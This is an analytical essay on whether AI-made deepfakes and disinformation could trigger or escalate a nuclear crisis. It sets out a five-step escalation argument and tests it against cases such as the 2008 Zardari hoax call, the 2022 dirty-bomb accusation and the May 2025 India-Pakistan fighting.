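# Could AI deepfakes and disinformation trigger or escalate a nuclear crisis?

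## How a fake could reach a nuclear decision

Since about 2018, analysts of nuclear strategy have argued over whether AI-made falsehoods could help start a nuclear war. Their central example is the deepfake, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to look or sound like a real person or event. A forged speech by a president, a fake picture of a burning airbase or a false item in an intelligence file might push two states into a confrontation or worsen one already under way. Other analysts reply that governments have direct lines to one another, their own sensors and staff whose job is to check information. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no past case settles the argument.

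### Crises and the people who decide in them

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and their use becomes a real possibility. *Three Tweets to Midnight*, the Stanley Foundation's readout of an October 2017 roundtable, uses the political scientist Michael Brecher's description of how any international crisis begins. Leaders receive information about a change in their surroundings, then perceive a threat to basic values, a probability of military involvement and a limited time to respond. By this description, the information does not have to be true, so a good enough fake can start a crisis just as a real event can.

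In most nuclear-armed states a single political leader decides whether to use the weapons, and the roundtable's chairs put the time available at four minutes or less in some scenarios. The deadlines are tightest under "launch on warning", which means firing missiles after an incoming strike is detected but before the enemy warheads arrive. Leaders face pressure to do this because many land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that an attacker can target. The warning comes from an early warning system, the satellites, radars and command centres that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. Most of a crisis moves far more slowly, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had thirteen days over Cuba in 1962. The four-minute figure therefore matters mainly for a false warning of attack, and much less for a forged video that officials have days to check.

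A fake has to be more convincing to trigger a nuclear crisis than to escalate one already under way, because officials need less evidence to believe in an attack they already consider plausible. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a piece of footage is twenty times more likely to appear if an attack is real than if it is not. In a quiet month, an official who puts the chance of attack at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 in 500 after seeing the footage. In a crisis, an official who starts at 1 in 20 should raise it to slightly more than 1 in 2.

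Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is spread without that intent. A leader who receives it often cannot tell which it is, and an AI system's error can do the same damage as a deliberate fake. The term "synthetic intelligence" therefore covers any false material made by AI, whether forged or mistaken, that enters a state's intelligence reporting. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could bring on a nuclear war without malice, by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and overloading decision-makers with information. The danger in all these cases is inadvertent escalation, in which a state moves towards nuclear use because it misreads the other side, not because it planned to.

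### Two routes to a leader

A fake can reach a leader through the public and the media. Someone posts it, other accounts amplify it, broadcasters pick it up, and the leader sees it in a headline or faces a crowd demanding action. A fake can also reach the leader through intelligence and warning channels. An analyst mistakes a forged intercept or satellite image for a real one and includes it in an assessment, which then goes into the leader's briefing.

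In *Retweets to Midnight*, the opening chapter of a 2020 Hoover Institution book, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas point out that governments monitor social media partly to work out what foreign leaders intend. A public fake can therefore end up in an official report, where it carries an analyst's authority.

The technology of nuclear command has never been completely separate from the rest of the world, as Stanford researcher Herbert Lin noted in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the scientists' disarmament organisation Pugwash (Lin, 2025). The technology relies on commercial satellites and shares links with conventional forces, and the leaders at the top of the command chain read the same corrupted information feeds as everyone else.

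False information can still mislead a human who controls the launch decision. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising a nuclear launch, but their agreement doesn't cover the information that the person giving the order relies on. Lin asked what "in the loop" would mean for a president who learned everything from screens driven by GPT. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also warns that AI spread across the whole command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they see.

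### The argument in five premises

For a fake to bring two states closer to nuclear use, five things have to happen:

1. A convincing fake reaches people who matter: a leader, the leader's advisers, or a public whose anger the leader has to reckon with.
2. Those people believe it, or cannot rule it out.
3. Correction comes too late.
4. A decision changes because of it.
5. The adversary answers with a step towards nuclear use.

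If any step fails, the sequence stops. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Even odds at each of the five steps would give 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, and a tense crisis probably raises several of them at once, so peacetime estimates would be misleading.

The second premise is easier to satisfy than it looks. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, argues that disinformation need only create enough uncertainty that "caution feels like weakness". A leader who thinks a report is probably false may still put forces on alert, because ignoring a true report would be far worse than reacting to a false one.

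A false claim can spread much further than its correction. Researchers at MIT studied rumours on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet falsehoods than truths. In April 2018 a self-described cardiologist claimed that a photograph of two child victims of a Syrian gas attack was a fake. Users retweeted the claim 12,569 times in under a week. His correction, posted two days after the original, got 43 retweets. This is good evidence about the public, but it applies poorly to presidents, who can consult intelligence services. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, raises a different concern about officials, that faster warning may leave them less time to interpret a signal and consult others about it.

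Governments and engineers have designed safeguards against specific steps by which a fake could reach a nuclear decision. Provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was changed, is meant to stop people from believing a fake. A crisis hotline, a direct and protected channel between two governments or militaries, is meant to bring the correction in time. Sensor redundancy, which means confirming a warning with sensors that work on different physical principles, protects the early warning system.

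One small episode included most of the steps on this list. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, apparently mistook a false news story for a real Israeli nuclear threat and, before anyone corrected him, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel made no nuclear move. Asif's response was also only a tweet, which is easy to send and which a government can let drop.

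### From social media to deepfakes

The early work had little to do with AI. The chairs of the 2017 roundtable were worried about social media, and they thought it unlikely that a leader would see something false and immediately reach for nuclear weapons. They expected influence to build up over the days, weeks or years before a decision, and to do most harm in the early phases of a crisis. They reasoned from psychology that stress narrows attention and makes people less receptive to information that contradicts their beliefs, and that leaders who think they are losing tend to take bigger risks. If a leader makes a nuclear decision by intuition in a few minutes, it will depend largely on what they already believed, which a long disinformation campaign can influence.

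Jablanski and colleagues developed the same idea using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Social media encourage fast thinking. Leaders also face information overload, as their agencies and voters send them conflicting accounts at the same time, and this may paralyze them or lead them to choose hastily.

The paper replays the Cuban Missile Crisis with modern media. Amateur investigators find the Soviet missiles on commercial satellite images and publish them on 12 October 1962, four days before Kennedy saw the evidence. Pentagon officials who favour an invasion leak the plan from anonymous accounts. Kennedy loses the days of private discussion that produced the blockade, and perhaps also the freedom to choose which of Khrushchev's letters to answer. This is a good thought experiment but a stretch as an argument about deepfakes, because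 much of the harm comes from *true* information becoming public too early. Trolls and planted doubts contribute less.

The authors wrote that the causal mechanisms need more study, and that reasoning from individual psychology to public opinion is "suggestive, but not dispositive". The 2017 chairs had also listed effects that could reduce the risk. Citizen investigators expose lies, and one participant had estimated the range of a North Korean missile from live social media reports while it was still in the air. Leaders who cannot keep military preparations secret may also become more cautious.

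The best-known image of this fear is "wormhole escalation", Rebecca Hersman's term for a sudden jump to a much higher level of conflict that skips the steps between. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), which Hersman wrote at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, challenges the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who pictured escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs running from a low-level crisis to all-out nuclear war. On a ladder, each side can see roughly where it stands and what the next step up would be. This requires both sides to share an idea of what counts as a proportionate response. Hersman doubts that they do, especially for cyber attacks and disinformation, which have no agreed rung.

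Hersman described several ways in which disinformation could open such a hole, and they put strain on different premises:

- In a "fake-out", a falsehood is so compelling that leaders act before anyone exposes it. This is the five-premise chain in its plain form.
- Through the "front door", the leader knows that the story is false or incomplete and acts anyway, because domestic pressure makes inaction look weak. Here the public does the believing, and a private correction to the leader achieves nothing.
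- When an adversary "floods the zone", officials drown in contradictory accounts and respond slowly. Delay can cost a state dearly, but it is not obviously a step towards nuclear use. In some crises it would help.

The front-door case seems the most important of these because it bypasses the safeguard that critics rely on most, the leader's access to better information. Secrecy makes it worse because, as Hersman observes, the public knows very little about how nuclear command works and so has little basis for doubting a rumour that the system has failed or that the president is unfit to run it.

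Hersman's main real-world case is less alarming than her theory. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, India bombed a target inside Pakistan, and Pakistan struck back and captured an Indian pilot. False stories spread widely in both countries. India claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, but US officials reportedly counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. Yet the crisis ended there, without the sudden "wormhole" escalation her theory describes. Hersman suggests that the incompatible stories may have helped to end it, because each government could tell its own people that it had won. She calls this a "house of cards" that could fall in the next crisis, and she may be right.

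In 2021 Marina Favaro, a consultant at King's College London, tried to compare the threat from false information with other technological threats. In her study, *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, she examined which emerging technologies would most destabilise a crisis over the following ten years, using Britain as the example. She drew up a list of 10 technologies from published work and interviews with experts and policymakers. Experts then scored them, and a machine-learning algorithm sorted the scores into four clusters, which reflect how much impact a technology might have and how feasible it is to use. Favaro named the clusters "distort", "compress", "thwart" and "illuminate".

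The "distort" cluster, which includes deepfakes and false signals fed to satellites, came out as the most dangerous. King's College London's *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation* (2021) explains that these tools could cut both decision time and awareness of what is going on, and that they are cheap. A phone app makes a passable deepfake, and a satellite jammer bought online runs off a car's power socket. The experts also feared that if deepfakes got into classified data feeds, leaders might stop trusting their own intelligence services and strike blindly, possibly first.

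That fear reverses the second premise, because the leader's mistake is now to disbelieve something true. A related problem in public life is called the "liar's dividend", the advantage a liar gains when people know fakes exist and can therefore dismiss genuine evidence. The algorithm behind the ranking grouped expert opinions, so the ranking shows what specialists feared in 2021, before the current generation of AI tools, but not whether they were right.

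### Lin's scenarios, and Taiwan in particular

By 2026 the discussion centred on generative AI. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Lin argues that large language models can produce enormous volumes of misleading content and enable people with little expertise to do so. In a passage republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), he writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". He concludes that fake information can directly increase nuclear risk. In August, Tucker's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reported a similar warning from a US special operations leader.

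Lin describes three scenarios that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls hypothetical yet plausible: a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. According to *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), AI in these scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear states use to show one another their intentions.

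A hypothetical example about Taiwan shows where those mechanisms would have to take effect. China is holding large exercises around the island, and a recording appears in which a Chinese commander seems to order missile units to prepare nuclear warheads.

The recording reaches US analysts almost at once because they are searching for exactly this kind of evidence. It arrives among hundreds of other items, and analysts have to treat each plausible lead as potentially meaningful, which is Lin's point about overload. Convincing them is harder, because preparing warheads involves vehicles and crews that the United States has its own means of looking for. If it finds none, the recording becomes much less convincing, although the preparations could still have gone undetected. Correcting the record could take hours or days, and the president has to choose a military posture in the meantime.

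Suppose that the president moves nuclear-armed aircraft closer to the region as a precaution. China's leaders would then face a real and alarming move, even though the recording that prompted it was fake. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026), a forecasting study that looks ahead to 2030, puts the baseline risk of nuclear conflict between the two countries at 1.3 per cent. It finds that forward deployment of US nuclear weapons raises the likelihood of nuclear use from 1.1 to 3.4 per cent, and that Taiwan is the most escalatory setting. Part of that increase may reflect the crisis rather than the deployment, because governments deploy nuclear weapons when relations are already terrible.

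China's response would also be hard to interpret. Its DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so Washington could mistake a conventional dispersal of DF-26 launchers for a nuclear one. In his Pugwash talk, Lin gave a similar example without a forgery, in which a Chinese early warning satellite detects a missile launch from a US destroyer and China interprets it as an attack on satellites. The US Navy used a ship-launched missile of that type against a satellite in 2008.

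In this example, the fake matters only early on, because by the time anyone exposes the recording, each side is reacting to the other's real forces. The chain is most likely to break at belief, because the United States can check for itself, and at the change of decision, because a president would rarely move nuclear forces on one recording alone.

### Saalman's objection

Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), thinks AI is unlikely to trigger the use of nuclear weapons. Commenting on an institute report in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* (2020), she called AI technologies "enablers" and said that regional trends, geopolitical tension and misinterpreted signals must also be part of the explanation. AI Frontiers' June 2026 essay, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, makes a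 similar point in its title.

Saalman was speaking mainly about AI inside nuclear forces and related systems, before anyone could make a persuasive fake video from a typed sentence. Her argument still holds fairly well, because it concerns what makes leaders willing to act, and better forgeries do not provide that.

Saalman does list misinterpreted signalling among the things that could escalate a crisis to the nuclear level, with AI contributing, and the SIPRI report warns that premature adoption of AI could lead to inadvertent escalation. A forged order or a fake troop movement could produce a misinterpreted signal. So her view counts against the claim that a fake could cause nuclear use by itself, but it hardly weakens the claim that a fake could make an existing crisis worse.

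Lin and Saalman disagree about Lin's phrase "direct driver". To support it, one would want a case in which false information created a confrontation between nuclear states that had no serious quarrel. None of Lin's scenarios is such a case. The NATO exercise comes closest because it involves a new crisis, but that crisis too draws on decades-old hostility between Russia and the alliance.

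## False statements by leaders, and whether hotlines correct them

The best-known case of a false statement drawing a nuclear threat involved no AI. On 20 December 2016 the website AWDNews published a poorly faked story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent troops into Syria. Dunya News pointed out that Moshe Yaalon, the man quoted, had resigned in May. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noticed that the headline attributed the threat to the "Israeli Defense Minister" and the first paragraph attributed it to a former one. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed the story anyway, and late on 23 December he tweeted a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

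Israel's defence ministry replied less than a day later, also on Twitter, Egypt Independent reported. It told Asif that Yaalon had never said it. Asif deleted his tweet, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The story had already been online for three days when Asif tweeted, and nobody had corrected him before then. Israel could correct him only because he made his mistake in public. If he had quietly asked the armed forces to raise their alert level, Israel would have had no statement to respond to.

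Only the last of the five premises clearly failed, because Israel responded with a denial and made no threat of its own. This was an easy choice because Israel knew it had threatened nobody, could see what had misled Asif, and had no crisis with Pakistan at the time.

### Two faked presidents

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It spread on Facebook, Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. The head looked too large for the body and the voice was too deep. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, and Zelensky responded with a real one the same day. The fake failed to convince people, and there is no sign that any Ukrainian unit surrendered because of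 it.

Forgers can now make far more convincing videos, so the Zelensky video is weak evidence about today's fakes. The advance warning and the quick reply would still help, because neither depends on viewers noticing visual flaws such as the oversized head in that video.

The Putin fake was more dangerous because it aired on channels people trusted and some listeners believed it. On 5 June 2023 hackers broke into radio and television stations in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border and broadcast a speech in a voice like Vladimir Putin's. It announced a Ukrainian invasion, martial law in three border regions and a general mobilisation. The speech was plausible because armed groups had raided the Belgorod region from Ukraine in the preceding weeks. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the same day that Putin had given no such speech, and the denial came before anyone in authority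 acted on it. A foreign government that heard the broadcast would have had reason to worry, because mobilisation is a military step. But mobilisation also moves very large numbers of people, and the lack of any such movement would soon have given that government reason to doubt the broadcast.

Both presidents could still speak through their own channels. A fake would take longer to deny if the leader were in hospital or a cyber attack had cut the capital's communications.

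### What a hotline can settle

A hotline lets a government ask privately whether a statement is genuine. Washington and Moscow set up the first one in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when some messages had taken hours to arrive. It was a pair of teleprinter links that carried text rather than voice, because speech invites mistranslation and hasty replies. Each side wrote in its own language. The operators encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that one side had delivered to the other beforehand. A message that decrypted into sensible Russian in Washington had almost certainly come from someone with the matching tape.

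The equipment has changed several times since, but the security of the messages still depends on the channel and its encryption keys. A forger who could imitate the leader's voice perfectly would still have to break into a written link to send a false message on it.

Leaders do much of their talking outside hotlines, however. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, lists 20 hoaxes that reached senior politicians by ordinary telephone or video call. The victims include Donald Trump in 2018 and Emmanuel Macron in 2019, either of whom could have ordered a nuclear strike. Most of the callers needed little technology. In March 2022 someone posing as an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. As a result, the defence secretary, Ben Wallace,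 spoke to someone impersonating the Ukrainian prime minister. Walker calls the lapses so far "broadly procedural", and expects cloned voices and faces to help hoaxers keep leaders on the line for longer.

Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, received a hoax call in the middle of a real nuclear crisis. On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Zardari and threatened military action. Dawn reported that tension was so high that some of Zardari's staff had decided to skip the standard procedures, including verification. According to Reuters, Pakistan kept its air force on "highest alert" for the next 24 hours.

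The caller also tried Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but her officials ran checks and did not put him through. Rice later rang the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had called Zardari, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, Mukherjee (2008) said that India had learned of the call from "friends from third countries" and had then told Pakistan that he never made it.

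This hoax got further than the Asif story or either of the faked presidents. Zardari's government believed it, and Pakistan changed its military posture during an alert that lasted about a day, though India made no countermove. The hoax also supports the earlier point that a fake need not be as persuasive during a crisis, since Islamabad already expected a threat from Delhi that week. The same caller tried two offices, and the one that followed its procedures was not fooled. A call back to Mukherjee's office could have exposed the hoax in minutes. The two armies also had a hotline, which they used in May 2025 to arrange an end to that month's fighting, but nobody thought to use it during the hoax.

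### An accusation from a real minister

Encrypting a call can't establish whether the caller is telling the truth. On 23 October 2022, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had nearly finished a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material, and would set it off and blame Russia for a nuclear attack. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts the same day to make the same claim. The chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, called the American and British military chiefs the next day. The lines worked and nobody doubted who was calling, but the other governments still needed to know whether the two men were telling the truth.

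DFRLab's *Kremlin media used claims of Ukraine creating a dirty bomb* (2022) found that the accusation had already circulated, without any evidence, on Russian websites, YouTube and Facebook around the start of the invasion in February. In October Russia's foreign ministry offered pictures, but one was a real photograph with a false caption. Slovenia's government recognised it as a 2010 picture from its own radioactive waste agency, showing smoke detectors.

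Washington, London and Paris rejected the claim almost at once as "transparently false". They had US monitoring to go on, as well as distrust of Moscow. A senior US military official told reporters that the Ukrainians were not building such a bomb and that the United States monitored the question "on a daily basis", according to The Washington Times (2022). Like the Zelensky video, the claim failed because its audience did not believe it.

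The story still frightened people, and the chain of five premises fits this case badly. Western officials became more worried because they disbelieved the story, since a government that invents a pretext may be about to use it. Hennigan (2022) reported in *Time* that on 24 October Russia's defence ministry said its forces were preparing to operate under radioactive contamination. Two days later Putin repeated the accusation and oversaw an annual drill that simulated a "massive" nuclear strike. When asked whether this was the prelude to a staged attack, Biden said he did not know.

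CSIS's *Six Days in October*, which reconstructs the episode day by day, gives five possible motives:

- Russia was preparing the ground for using a nuclear weapon.
- It was making a veiled nuclear threat.
- Its leaders sincerely believed in the Ukrainian bomb.
- They wanted to frighten Russians into supporting the war.
- They wanted to distract attention from something else.

CSIS finds the first and third comparatively strong on public evidence. It considers the veiled threat weaker because Russia made no clear demand and US officials saw no unusual movement of Russian nuclear forces.

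Polina Sinovets is much surer of the motive in *At the brink*, a 2026 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In Drollette's summary of her account, Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible tactical nuclear strike. His aim was to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from southern Kherson across the Dnipro river. The place and the month fit her account, but the warnings stopped abruptly on 28 October, and the troops did not finish crossing until 9 November. If fear of a nuclear strike was protecting the retreat, Moscow gave up that protection nearly two weeks early. It may have judged by then that the most dangerous part of the retreat was over.

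The ministers' calls probably did little to end the episode. They gave Western governments a chance to reject the claim directly, and led to Gerasimov's first conversation with his American counterpart, Mark Milley, since May. But Russian officials kept repeating the accusation for days. Shoigu's calls to India and China on the 26th may have mattered more. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. US officials, who had encouraged both countries to speak out, later said that pressure from India and China helped deter Putin. That claim is uncertain, because the officials were assessing their own diplomacy and Putin may never have intended to use a nuclear weapon.

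International inspections came too late to be the main reason Russia's warnings stopped. Kyiv offered to open two nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as The Daily Signal noted at the time. On 3 November, six days after Russia's last explicit warning, the agency reported that its inspectors had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at the three places they had visited so far. The prospect of a visit may have made Russia's story harder to maintain. The findings also gave governments outside the dispute evidence that did not depend on Kyiv's word or Moscow's.

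American restraint also deserves some credit. The US response was almost entirely verbal, and CSIS argues that this was wise because the Russians might have been sincere. A leader who fears a staged attack would see a US bomber patrol as confirmation.

### How hotlines fail

Sceptics of the deepfake danger rely heavily on hotlines, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has argued for several years that they rely on them too much. Its latest publication, Murphy's *Lost Signals* (2026), asks whether leaders can still trust the hotlines that governments built after 1962 and recommends political and technical changes. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, IST's account of a workshop in Geneva, calls the existing bilateral hotlines "ill-equipped" and notes that nobody designed them with today's emerging technologies in mind.

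*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) sorts the weaknesses of hotlines into diplomatic and technical ones. The diplomatic ones look worse. A government can decline to answer, as China did after the United States found a Chinese surveillance balloon over US territory in 2023. China has also said that it supports better crisis communication once general security conditions improve, so the line would become available when it was least needed.

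Governments can also use a hotline to make threats. US and Russian forces in Syria had a line for keeping out of each other's way, which worked at first. Then, according to Steins, Russia began to send ambiguous threats over it, and each side came to doubt what the other said. Eventually Russia warned the Americans to leave a position before an attack, and they replied that they were staying. Every message in that exchange was authentic and arrived on time, but Russia misread the reply and attacked, suffering dozens of casualties.

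On the technical side, Steins fears impersonation, cyber attack and electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. One example given of AI impersonation is a 2022 video call to European politicians from someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv. German journalists later traced the footage to a genuine interview that the hoaxers had re-edited, so this looks like another hoax done without AI.

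Steins recommends four things:

- Governments should agree on voluntary rules for hotlines, including an answer at any hour, no escalatory messages and a clear way to authenticate the sender.
- They should use the lines routinely, as the US and Russian risk reduction centres do with daily exchanges, and tie messages to events that the other side can check, such as missile tests.
- They should add a hardened network with many nodes that can work without GPS or the internet.
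- Each device should check the sender's body (voice, fingerprint, iris or face), and senders could use preset codes for messages such as "No launch detected".

Routine use seems the most valuable of these measures. Staff who exchange messages every day know what a normal one looks like and are more likely to use the hotline when something odd happens. The biometric checks vary in quality. Walker suggested voice recognition software in 2022, but Steins rates voiceprints as only moderately secure and highly open to misuse, which is unsurprising given voice cloning. Iris scans rate best. They would help most on the informal calls where the known hoaxes took place, if leaders accepted them there.

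The hardened network is called CATALINK. IST helps promote it, so IST has an interest in finding the existing hotlines inadequate. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* describes CATALINK as a voluntary tool that would be "free from interference, spoofing, or jamming". That would protect against a cut cable or a forged message, but it would not have made China answer in 2023 or prevented Shoigu's false claim.

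### When the truth looks fake

Disinformation can lead people to doubt real evidence as well as believe forgeries. This doubt is known as the liar's dividend, but honest people may doubt real evidence even when no liar has encouraged them to.

Twomey and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the Ukraine war from the first seven months of 2022 and sorted them by theme. Much of the misinformation they found came from people calling real material a deepfake. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. The sample contains only tweets that discuss deepfakes, so it can't be used to estimate how common such doubts were among the public, let alone among officials. It does show that some people already doubted real material when deepfakes were still rather bad.

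Iranian authorities reported that US strikes on 28 February 2026 hit a school in Minab and killed around 170 people, most of them children. When Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves, opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated, but investigators confirmed that it was authentic. Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026) describe this case and one more relevant to nuclear crises in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025, Israel warned residents of Tehran to leave areas that it was about to bomb, and many Iranians doubted the warnings because forged emergency alerts were circulating beside the official ones. Decades of lies from their own state had already left people with no source they trusted, and AI made that distrust worse.

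Forgeries could also make a leader's reassurance less convincing. In October 1962 Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his agreement to withdraw the missiles from Cuba, because the usual channels were too slow. Washington had no reason to suspect that the broadcast was forged. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a leader who means to back down always broadcasts a reassurance, and that a leader who is planning an attack does so half the time, as a trick. Hearing a reassurance then doubles the odds that the leader means to back down. Now suppose that whenever the leader stays silent, a forger fakes a reassurance half the time. One will then be heard before three out of four attacks, and hearing it will raise the odds by only a third.

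A confirmation over the hotline rules out forgery and brings the factor back up to two. It cannot raise the factor any higher, because a leader who is planning an attack can also lie on a secure line. To go beyond that, the leader has to do something visible that an attacker would not want to do, such as sending bombers back to their bases. This is why Steins wants messages tied to actions that the other side can verify.

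Hotlines don't reach the public. If voters refuse to believe a genuine correction, a leader who knows the truth may still feel unable to back down, which is the "front door" problem that Hersman described. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020) make a related point in a later chapter of the Hoover Institution book that opens with *Retweets to Midnight*. When a government spreads useful falsehoods in a crisis, its own public and elites may come to believe them, and then any way out of the crisis looks like weakness.

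### Should governments make deepfakes themselves?

Democracies could make deepfakes as well as be targeted by them. A false order in an enemy commander's voice, for example, might save lives in a war. *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a 2023 Brookings Institution report by Daniel Byman and colleagues, proposes a "deepfakes equities process", in which the agencies that a fake could affect would weigh its benefits and drawbacks before anyone released it. One purpose is to avoid needlessly provoking a response. The process is modeled on the procedure US agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. As Biometric Update noted, the report does not rule out using deepfakes against an adversary.

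This is a sensible but limited step, and it would at least include diplomats in the discussion with the people who want to run the operation. The case for a flat ban on faking a nuclear-armed adversary's leaders, or one's own in dealings with it, seems stronger than the report allows. The gain from any one fake is usually small and local. Once the adversary discovers it, every later reassurance from the same government becomes easier to dismiss, including one that a president might need the other side to believe within minutes.

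## Fake battlefield reports and satellite images, and whether they can be authenticated

While India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, false accounts of the fighting reached millions of people. Each country has roughly 170 nuclear warheads, and Pakistan keeps the option of using them first against a conventional attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. The conflict is the most direct recent test of whether a fake battlefield report can push states towards using nuclear weapons.

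### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. On 1 May, before the missile strikes began, someone posted a fake clip on X in which Donald Trump seemed to threaten to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India. Within a day, other users had added a correction, called a Community Note. The clip appears in *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by the London research institute ISD of false claims on X during the conflict.

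India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir on 7 May, and Pakistan said it had shot down Indian jets. Pakistani accounts posted photographs that they said showed a wrecked Rafale fighter, but the pictures were of older Indian aircraft that had crashed in 2021 and 2024. Pakistan's claim was still partly true, because India had lost jets, which it confirmed only about a month later.

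On 8 May an official Pakistani government account posted a threat of a "befitting reply" with a montage that included a clip from the video game Arma III. The post drew 2.4 million views, and its Community Note took more than 20 hours to appear. The same day a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that India had downed two of Pakistan's JF-17 fighters. Alam (2025), in *Fact Check*, established the next day that the forger had put AI-altered audio on a video from December 2024. ISD found two posts of the deepfake with about 1.2 million views in total, neither with a Community Note. Mainstream news debates also featured the video before anyone debunked it, according to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster.

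At about eleven that night, Indian time, a Hindu nationalist account claimed that the whole port of Karachi was "in ashes". Another account supported the claim with footage that actually showed a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels then reported an attack on the port. On 9 May the port's X account announced "heavy damage", but the port blamed the post on a hacker. Television channels in both countries also falsely reported successes against strategic targets and the capture of territory (Wan, 2026, *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*).

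India struck Pakistani air bases early on 10 May, among them Nur Khan, near Islamabad. A viral video said to show the damage there was of Khartoum airport, and a plane in it had "Sudan" written on its tail. A rumour also spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, where Pakistan tested parts of its bomb design in the 1980s, and Indian accounts on X posted invented reports of radiation leaks. BOOM's *All the misinformation around Operation Sindoor* (2025) found that one video of the supposed attack was old. India's air force denied hitting the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked.

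That afternoon Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. They did not have to determine which of the week's videos were real before agreeing.

### How much of it AI made

Old footage was far more common than AI. BOOM (2025), an Indian fact-checking organisation, published 101 fact-checks that May, 69 of them about the conflict. Of the 101, 64.4 per cent dealt with old or unrelated material and 13 involved AI. Those figures cover the whole month, but at most 13 of the 69 checks on the conflict (19 per cent) can have involved AI. At least 33 of the 69 must have dealt with old or unrelated material, because only 32 checks were on other subjects.

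The count's weakness is that it gives a fake seen by ten people the same weight as one seen by three million. Other researchers looked at more posts but did not sort them in this way. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 misleading posts on X, of which 179 came from verified accounts and only 73 carried Community Notes. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a great deal of AI video on YouTube and TikTok, much of it showing imaginary air battles or sexualised images of Indian women in uniform. Such videos may have hardened opinion, but it is hard to imagine an officer mistaking them for intelligence.

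### Did any of it change a decision?

Two SIPRI researchers have judged the disinformation dangerous. In *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), the press release that launched the institute's 2025 Yearbook, Matt Korda said that strikes on "nuclear-related military infrastructure", combined with "third-party disinformation", had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". In January 2026 Wilfred Wan went further, writing that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", with direct nuclear confrontation "a possibility".

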